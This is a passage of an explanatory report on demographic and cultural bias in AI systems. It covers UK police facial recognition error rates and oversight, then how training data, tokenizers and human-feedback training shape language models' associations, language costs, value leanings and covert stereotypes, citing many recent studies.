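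The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The *Summary* suggests that it is about 0.8 or lower, where the large differences appear. It puts the software's success at finding the right person at over 99 per cent "at the operational setting", and in the laboratory's results only thresholds in that range reach that rate. The data protection regulator had not known about any of this either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

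### Can officers catch the errors?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and police are supposed to look for other evidence before they act. These checks presumably remove many errors. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

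However, these checks are difficult because a search of 19 million faces returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and the operator has to reject them. David White and colleagues found in 2015 that Australian passport staff who chose from such lists made errors about half the time. They did no better than untrained students, though specialist examiners did considerably better.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that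 the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Keeping those photographs exposes the people in them to false matches.

According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter threshold, only 14 per cent had done so, which suggests that police had probably not gone back to that threshold.

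Face recognition errors can get past the checks and lead to an arrest. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

### A new algorithm and a new law

The government plans to replace both the software and the rules. In December 2025 it said it had bought a new algorithm "which can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was describing it as an algorithm "without bias", which forces could begin using in 2027. The earlier wording is more informative because it ties the claim to particular settings.

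*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a National Physical Laboratory test of different software, shows why the settings matter. The software scans passers-by on camera and compares them with a watchlist. Differences in false alerts by race and sex were statistically significant at a threshold of 50 (on the software's own scale) but not at 55. The laboratory judged the system inequitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces. The better result at 55 is partly due to small numbers. Only three volunteers triggered a false alert, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, which is too few to reveal a difference between groups unless it is extreme.

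The government's legal plans, announced on 4 November 2026, would require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. They would also create a statutory code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The rules are currently scattered across several laws, which the inspectorate said made it harder for forces to know their legal basis for searching. One proposed rule would limit face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present, which makes sense for street cameras but would not restrict searches of stored photographs.

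William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into law, who would judge whether a use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament. A duty to test for bias will achieve little if police forces can pass the test at one threshold and then search at another, or if the test compares only one category at a time, such as race or sex.

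### Unequal use

Even error-free software could add to inequality if police used it more on some groups. South Wales Police let officers photograph a person with a phone and check the face against custody photographs and other databases. In 2025 they did this to 257 adults and 14 children. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report on the force's own figures, ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those checked, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of arrests.

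That means about 65 people, compared with about 30 expected from the arrest figures. The numbers are small, as the force pointed out, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. It does not prove that officers were prejudiced. Officers scan people they cannot otherwise identify, including missing people and the dead, and neither the population nor the arrest figures show who those people are. Arrest figures may also reflect unequal policing, which would make the scans look more proportionate than they are. The force accepted that the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and said it would keep its approach under review.

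Differences in search rates and error rates multiply. If police search for members of one group twice as often per head, and each search is five times as likely to return an innocent person from that group, its members face ten times the risk of a false match. A better algorithm can reduce only the difference in error rates, because officers choose whom to scan.

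## Training text: which people, places and languages it covers

Like face recognition software, language models tend to work best for groups that their training data cover well. Much of their pre-training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive. English makes up about 41 per cent of the archive, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). German, with about 135 million speakers, makes up 6 per cent, and Arabic, with about 370 million, makes up 0.65 per cent, so the archive holds roughly 25 times as much German per speaker as Arabic. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up 0.0001 per cent each.

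The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. A model learns how people usually describe women or Nigeria, whether or not those descriptions are accurate.

### How patterns in text become associations

The clearest demonstration comes from *word embeddings*, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Software calculates the list from the other words that appear near that word, so words that appear near similar words get similar lists.

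Suppose that in some collection of text "nurse" appears near "she" 80 times and near "he" 20 times, which gives the list (80, 20). "Engineer" gets (15, 85), "woman" gets (90, 10) and "man" gets (10, 90). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

**similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)**

"Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.99 with "woman" and 0.35 with "man", a difference of 0.64 towards "woman". "Engineer" has a similarity of 0.28 with "woman" and 1.00 with "man", a difference of 0.72 towards "man". These differences can arise even if no sentence in the collection states that nurses are women. Real embeddings work the same way but use several hundred numbers per word.

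Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used such differences in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They took embeddings trained on Common Crawl and word lists from psychological tests of unconscious bias. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, and men's names were closer to career words while women's were closer to family words. The embeddings also contained accurate information about employment, as occupations more closely associated with female words tended to have a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.90).

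Modern language models represent each word with numbers that change with the sentence, rather than with one fixed list. They still learn by predicting which words go together, so they pick up the same kinds of association. The 0.90 correlation raises the question of whether these associations only describe an unequal world or also distort it.

### Women, men and age

Age is well suited to answering that question because official statistics record it. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but in every online collection the researchers examined, women were younger than men or looked younger. The gap was 6.5 years among celebrities on the film site IMDb, where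 the researchers knew people's true ages.

The census did not give age and sex together for each occupation, so the direct comparison used broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images. The online age gap was larger for jobs with more status and pay, though the correlations were only about 0.1, so status and pay each account for about 1 per cent of the variation.

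Text showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an open OpenAI model from 2019, the researchers measured how strongly the model associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with being male and with being old. The two associations correlated at 0.87, and eight other language models gave similar results. The associations also predicted real ages in the census to some extent, so they have some basis in fact. The IMDb figures suggest how distortion can arise even when every recorded age is correct. If film producers cast younger women and older men, pictures of the actors will show their ages accurately but give a misleading impression of the ages of women and men in general.

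Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether this affects people and hiring software. Americans who had just searched for and uploaded a picture of a woman in some occupation gave estimates of its workers' age that were 5.5 years lower, on average, than the estimates from those who had uploaded a picture of a man. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. The résumés with women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience than those with men's names.

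The model then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or one point over 25 years. That gap is small, but one point could decide who makes a shortlist. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. These differences would have partly cancelled out in a single-axis test that compared the average woman with the average man.

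### How ChatGPT ranks places

A language model can be made to choose which country has the best music, even though no census measures this. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham did this on a very large scale. The title adapts the "male gaze" of feminist film theory to suggest that a model's descriptions of places reflect the position of those who wrote its training text and built it.

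Between March and May 2025 they put questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" to GPT-4o mini and told it to answer with one name only. They used 311 comparisons, from better bread and business climate to "smellier people". These covered four geographical scales:

- 197 countries and territories
- the states of the US and Brazil
- 79 British and 91 American cities
- neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro

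They asked about every pair in both orders, because the model sometimes favoured whichever place was named first. For countries, that meant 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison, and the total across all scales was 20.3 million. A place gained a point for winning in both orders and lost one for losing in both. Mixed answers scored zero, so a country's total could range from −196 to 196.

In *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, Kerche and Graham (2026) report that ChatGPT tends to select higher-income regions as "better", "smarter", "happier" or "more innovative". African and Middle Eastern countries, and some in Asia and Latin America, ranked low much more often. The study sorts the causes into five types of bias.

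*Availability bias* comes from differences in how much text developers can easily collect. In an AI system's ranking of places by whether their people are "more artsy", France came first, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked near the bottom. China ranked in the middle despite its thousands of years of art and literature, and the researchers attribute this ranking to the dominance of English in the training data.

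*Pattern bias* comes from how often particular words occur together. The model ranked Chad last for where people are "smarter". Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked high and the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. The model could produce this ranking without school results if Brazilian and foreign writers mention discoveries and good schools more often alongside the rich south-east. Because the north has a larger Black, mixed and Indigenous population, the ranking also repeats an old racial hierarchy.

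A model can also condense many different accounts into one familiar story, which the study calls *averaging bias*. Iran ranked first for poetry traditions, probably because English-language writing about Iranian culture so often focuses on Rumi and Hafez. This focus helped Iran's ranking but obscured the rest of its literature.

*Trope bias* is the repetition of clichés that are too mild for a safety filter to catch. For example, the model rated Costa Rica, whose tourist slogan is "pura vida" (pure life), as having the best "vibes". Other answers were more harmful. When asked where people are more beautiful, the model favoured neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents in all three cities.

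In the last type, *proxy bias*, something countable stands in for a vague quality. The United States and Israel scored highly for "entrepreneurial spirit", which the researchers link to the many published figures on start-ups and venture capital. A street trader in Lagos may be just as enterprising but does not appear in those figures.

The rankings are well documented, but the explanations are more speculative. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive and did not test the rankings statistically against income or the amount of text about each place. The types also overlap so much that they can explain opposite results. For example, Kerche and colleagues use sparse coverage to explain both why a few famous stars raised Nigeria in the music ranking and why Western Sahara came last for musicians. Factual questions provide firmer evidence because they have right answers. The study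 cites WorldBench, a 2024 test in which language models made more factual errors about poorer countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Can developers correct it?

Kerche and colleagues regard such bias as "an intrinsic feature" of generative AI, which developers cannot simply correct. This is true in the sense that any model that learns from text will learn more about places that people have written about at length, and no developer can collect text that nobody has written or digitised. But this does not mean the rankings have to look as they do now.

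The method exaggerates how firm the model's preferences are. The researchers set its *temperature*, which controls randomness, to 0.1. At that setting, the software in effect raises the probability of each answer to the tenth power before choosing. A 60 to 40 preference for France over Ghana becomes about 98 to 2, so France wins almost every time and gets the same point as it would for an overwhelming preference. The preferences were also not always consistent. The model could choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A, so the rankings look tidy partly because of the scoring system.

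Forced-choice tests also hide the qualifications that ordinary users see, which is one of several reasons to doubt that these tests measure real behaviour. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it discussed several criteria and named several countries. All of them were rich and most were Western, so the more careful answer still leaned the same way.

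About 16 per cent of country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, despite the instruction to choose. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting traits such as ugliness and stupidity, and least common for topics such as safety and political stability. The researchers suspect that this reflects post-training, in which human raters mark down offensive answers. If so, developers can already change what the model says about places, though they may have only hidden the association rather than removed it.

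GPT-4o mini is also an old and small model. The researchers compared it with the larger GPT-4o on only one question, which places are more LGBTQ+ friendly, and found a 3 per cent difference. An audit of one model over three months cannot show that a bias survives new data and new training methods. The researchers recommend paying to digitise local archives and giving more weight to local sources, which they expect to reduce the harm without removing its cause. The disagreement is over how large that reduction could be. Studies of languages provide better evidence on this, because researchers have repeated similar measurements on successive generations of software.

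### What a sentence costs

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or even parts of a letter. Developers usually build the tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches perhaps 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in rarer scripts stay split into several tokens.

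Companies charge by the token. Suppose a sentence needs 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, and the price is $5 per million tokens. Processing a million sentences costs $100 in English and $300 in the other language. A model that can take in 120,000 tokens at once has room for 6,000 of the English sentences but only 2,000 of the others. If the model produces tokens at the same speed in both languages, users of the other language also wait three times as long for an equivalent reply.

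The table shows how many tokens a text needs for each token its English version needs. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) provides the figures for Indian languages, based on 2,009 translated sentences. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) provides those for Swahili and Amharic, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | Tokenizer of GPT-4o and later OpenAI models |
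|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Tamil | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Swahili | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Amharic | 10.0 | 6.8 |

The newer tokenizer uses far fewer tokens for most of these languages, but no fewer for Santali, an Indian language with its own script and over seven million speakers. It also removed an incentive to type Hindi in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that on GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters needed only 40 per cent as many tokens as the same text in its own script. On the newer tokenizer, the Latin version needs slightly more tokens than the version in Hindi's own script.

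Most of the people who publish these figures also build competing tokenizers or models. But most of the tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

Part of the gap comes from the languages themselves. The French translations in Serval (2026), *The Invisible Language Tax*, had 18 per cent more characters than the English originals, so French would probably need somewhat more tokens even if a tokenizer treated both languages alike. But much of it depends on which company developed the tokenizer. Chinese needs 5 per cent fewer tokens than English with the tokenizer from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but 40 per cent more with the one from Mistral, a French company. Of the seven tokenizers that Serval compared, Mistral's uses the fewest tokens for French.

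Serval built several tokenizers that differed only in the share of French in their training text. Raising that share from zero to a quarter cut the ratio of French to English tokens from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and raised English ones by 3.8 per cent. A modest amount of text in a language therefore brings most of the benefit, at least when the language is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet.

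Some developers have reduced the gap in token counts between English and languages with other scripts, and larger vocabularies can help. The newer tokenizers from Sarvam, an Indian company, use at most 2.5 times as many tokens as English for every Indian language tested, including 1.4 times for Odia and 1.8 times for Santali. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted about nine tokens per Amharic word with OpenAI's tokenizer and three with that of Google's Gemma 4, using the same text.

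For anyone committed to one model, the cost can differ greatly between languages. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. But prices differ even more between models than between languages. The Odia service would cost about 5,000 rupees on Sarvam's largest model, less than a tenth of the English price on GPT-4o.

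Long tasks can widen the gap further, because software often sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. In a simulation by Serval, a French conversation passed that threshold at turn 29, and the same conversation in English passed it at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although it used only 1.4 times as many tokens.

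### Which gaps in quality have narrowed

Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's test scores in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation, though 15 languages are too few to rule out a moderate one. Amharic needed by far the most tokens but scored 59 per cent. Wolof, which is spoken mainly in Senegal and uses the Latin alphabet, needed relatively few but scored 37 per cent, probably because the model's pre-training data contained much less Wolof. Fixing tokenizers would make these languages cheaper to use without making the answers much better.

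On multiple-choice questions, the best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gave each model's score in other languages as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, Claude Opus 4 reached 79 per cent and the small Claude Haiku 3.5 only 46 per cent. Anthropic now reports 98.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. The two versions used different translations of the test, so the comparison is approximate, but the translations alone are unlikely to explain such a large change. The gap is still much bigger for the small, cheap model, which matters if people in poorer countries are more likely to use one.

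Writing in a language is harder for a model than understanding a multiple-choice question and picking a letter, and the gaps between languages in writing are still wide. *Round-trip translation* can test this: a model translates an English text into another language and back, and judges compare the result with the original. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 91 on sequences of widely used languages and 75 on sequences of African and South American languages. The next-best model scored 44 on the African and South American sequences.

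Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models in a similar way. Translation quality correlated strongly with a language's share of Common Crawl (0.86 on a logarithmic scale), but languages with little text were at less of a disadvantage in newer models. The models also tended to accept ungrammatical sentences as correct. The researchers chose sentences that models find difficult, so the scores understate everyday performance. Still, a model used to check a Kinyarwanda leaflet may miss grammatical errors.

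Models are also less accurate when they work from documents in languages other than English. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking about African culture and news, GPT-5.2 scored about 98 in English but averaged 82 across ten African languages, even when given the relevant evidence. Its lowest score was about 71 in Swahili, which has more text online than most of the others, so the amount of text does not fully explain the differences. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that the gap with English was generally wider for languages with fewer resources. Of the models it compared, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.49 out of 1, but also the largest gap, scoring about a fifth lower on average in other languages.

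These tests concern questions with a right answer; on political disputes, the language of a question can also change which side a model takes.

Organisations that want to run a model on their own computers, to save money or keep data in the country, may be at a further disadvantage if they work in less widely used languages. *MGAL* (2026), a test with long documents, found that large open models matched closed ones in widely used languages but trailed them in others. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali needed 4.5 times as many tokens as English with two open models' tokenizers, but only 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o's. Not every open model has a less efficient tokenizer, however. OpenAI's open models use essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and Gemma 4's tokenizer is better than that one for Amharic.

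These figures cover only languages with enough translated text and enough translators to build a test. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish because they required an agreed written standard, and Kurdish has two competing standards and two scripts. The largest collections of test sentences cover around 200 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and nobody has measured the gap for most of the rest.

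## Training on human judgement: whose values are added, which stereotypes remain

A base model can continue a racist rant as fluently as a recipe because it was trained on web text that contains many of both. In post-training, developers decide how the chatbot should answer. They rely on the judgement of far fewer people than wrote the training text, so each person's views have more influence.

### Examples, ratings and a learned reward

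*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since varied the method, but its three steps are still the easiest way to understand post-training.

First, people write example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected examples for some 13,000 prompts. It chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best.

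Next, people compare answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices as well as possible, using this formula:

**chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

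Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If 73 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about one point higher than B's.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. No person has to read these answers, because the score is a proxy for what the contractors would have preferred.

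Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. The model did not necessarily learn Filipino or Bangladeshi values from them, because they followed OpenAI's instructions and took difficult cases to its researchers. For the training data, these instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Most of the prompts in the ranking step came from early customers, whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged these influences and did not claim that the contractors, researchers or customers were the right people to decide how the model should behave.

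### How a majority becomes a rule

The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. The reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, so its scores can't match every contractor's preferences where they disagree.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 80 per cent of raters are secular and 20 per cent religious, and 90 per cent of each group prefer the reply that suits them. The secular reply then wins 74 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so its score is about 1.05 points higher.

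The last step of training exaggerates this lead. If *d* is the difference in score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best possible result for the training procedure is:

**new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)**

If β is 0.2 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, it would end up giving the secular reply 99.5 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent of the raters were secular, it would end up giving the religious reply more than 95 per cent of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves the model in that direction. A minority of raters can therefore have almost no influence on the finished model, even if the company recruited them fairly and recorded their choices accurately.

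### Written principles

Companies now also write down how their models should behave. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to create training examples and rank answers, work that contractors did for InstructGPT. Written principles are easier to criticise than thousands of separate ratings because anyone can read them, but they also give a few authors a great deal of influence.

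OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public views with the company's rules for its models, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political and sexual content and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

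The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the rules than it seems, because the model that applied them had learned from human preferences and might have agreed with people even where the rules were vague. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, postpone or reject.

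### Changing the raters

Most datasets of ratings include little information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by linking each rating to a profile of the rater. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, some deliberately controversial, and rated up to four models' answers to each opening message. Most agreed that answers should be factual, but participants were divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values.

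The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, one of Meta's Llama models seven places lower among people in Asia, and a Mistral model seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the order of the top ten also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people. The ranking also varied by topic, with Claude 2 doing well in ordinary conversations but badly in controversial ones, perhaps partly because raters disliked refusals.

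Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel of 100 people, sometimes all from one group, choose the model they rated highest on average, and looked at how everyone else had rated it. In the American sample, a panel of men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than a representative panel's choices did. An all-white panel's choices suited the population as a whole slightly better than a representative panel's, so a company that checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel, even though its choices were worse for people who were not white.

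Better sampling would not satisfy everybody. Even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's first choice among the four on offer. PRISM probably understates how much people disagree, because its raters were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

### Answers that raters never see

Recruiting more varied raters helps only if they have varied answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. For each prompt, the researchers prepared answers with different values, for example one that stressed tradition, one that was secular and one in between. Choices varied widely within each country.

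The 21 models they tested varied much less. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The other 59 per cent would not necessarily be put off by the models' answers, because they include people just outside the range, and most people surveyed were fairly near the middle. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional answers.

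When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, as a company might to show its raters, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer. Raters who wanted one therefore usually had no way to show it. For this reason, the researchers found, standard training methods could not learn traditional preferences even from PRISM. Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60 per cent, so the models were evidently able to write traditional answers.

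### Does a model have a culture?

Researchers can also look for a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, authority and trust. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared five GPT models with such surveys and found that the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also found that telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in most cases.

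Some evidence suggests that post-training produces part of this pattern. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. The answers from OpenAI's base models were closer to the views of people with lower incomes, while those from its models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One model trained on human feedback gave answers approving of President Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, although the public was divided. We would expect this if training makes a model give a majority view almost every time. Post-training can also give a model national leanings, which matter most in disputes between countries.

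However, a model's questionnaire answers can change for reasons unrelated to values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that format changes, such as reversing the order of the options, often shifted answers by more than the real differences between human cultures. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), shuffling the options mostly preserved the pattern of a model's answers but changed their level. A person would not seem to have firm religious beliefs if reversing the options made their answers noticeably more religious. It is therefore misleading to call a model Protestant or Swedish because of its position on a map of cultures.

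This kind of instability does not account for Zhang and colleagues' results, because all 21 of their models leaned the same way when writing free answers to ordinary requests. It is safer to call this lean a tendency in what models write than a culture. Knowing about other cultures is a separate ability. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on 40 countries, and found that they placed countries' present values fairly accurately but were unreliable about how those values had changed.

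### Prejudice against dialects

Post-training has made chatbots much less likely to insult a group when someone asks about it directly. To test which stereotypes remained, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, *Nature*, 2024). African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, in which "she be working", for example, means that she usually works. The models then had to describe the writer or make a decision about them.

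Models associated the dialect with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations resembled the stereotypes that American students reported in the 1930s more than those in recent surveys. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models' associations were mostly positive. Human feedback had reduced the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted 69 per cent of dialect speakers and 62 per cent of standard English speakers. They also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs.

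Those percentages do not predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case from one line of text, and they come from GPT-4 and older models. But later studies have found related problems in ordinary replies and in other languages. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers judge GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's replies to ten varieties of English. The speakers rated replies to the less standard varieties as more stereotyping and condescending. In 2025, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found prejudice against speakers of German dialects. Unlike the earlier research, their study found more bias when the model was told that someone spoke a dialect than when it was shown the dialect. Developers may have tested for open prejudice against Black Americans and suppressed it, while few tested for prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

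Gender can also affect replies through the user's wording. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports a Johns Hopkins University test in which researchers asked four models for emails, job applications and resignation letters. When the researchers added wording more common among women, such as "maybe", "I think" and "our team", the models wrote simpler and less formal text. Imitation of the user's style explained at most about a third of the difference in complexity. Including a man's or woman's name in the prompt had virtually no effect, so a paired audit that changed only the name would have missed this difference.

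### Associations behind acceptable answers

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test to look for hidden associations in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). A model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and has to write one of them beside each word in a list that mixes home and work. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the scoring:

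**score = share of work words given to Ben + share of home words given to Julia − 1**

If a model gives Ben seven of eight work words and Julia six of eight home words, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 0 means no overall pattern, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations with race, gender, religion and health in models that had shown little bias on direct questions.

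Like the forced choices between countries, this test can make a slight leaning look like a strong one. A model that assigns "salary" to Ben might still treat Julia fairly when it has her whole employment record. Bai and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that the scores predicted biased choices in simple decisions, such as which of two people should study science. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link between test scores and discriminatory choices in medical cases. It found bias in all ten models tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status.

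It is unclear whether letting a model reason before it answers reduces bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found one only in some cases.

### Do reasoning tokens measure bias?

The human version of this test, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people sort words by pressing keys. Most are faster when, say, men share a key with career words and women with family words than when the pairs are reversed. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, replaced time with the number of tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026.

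Researchers told a model, for example, to always sort men under "family" and women under "career", and then asked where "Steve" belonged. In other runs, the instruction matched the stereotype. Across ten such tests, four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) generally used more tokens when the instruction contradicted the usual association. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more on average.

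Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens on pairings that contradicted race and gender stereotypes than on those that followed them. When the task paired men and women with career and family, the difference was about 67 tokens. The model refused 21 per cent of all tasks, and 84 per cent of its refusals came when the instruction followed the stereotype. With o3-mini, 85 per cent of refusals came when the instruction contradicted the stereotype. The main comparison excluded refusals, so long explanations of a refusal do not account for the result.

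Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training caused the reversal, but they leave the question open. Claude's reasoning often discussed bias and sometimes included the name of the psychological test. The name appeared more often when the instruction contradicted the stereotype, the condition in which Claude used fewer tokens, so recognising the test does not explain the pattern.

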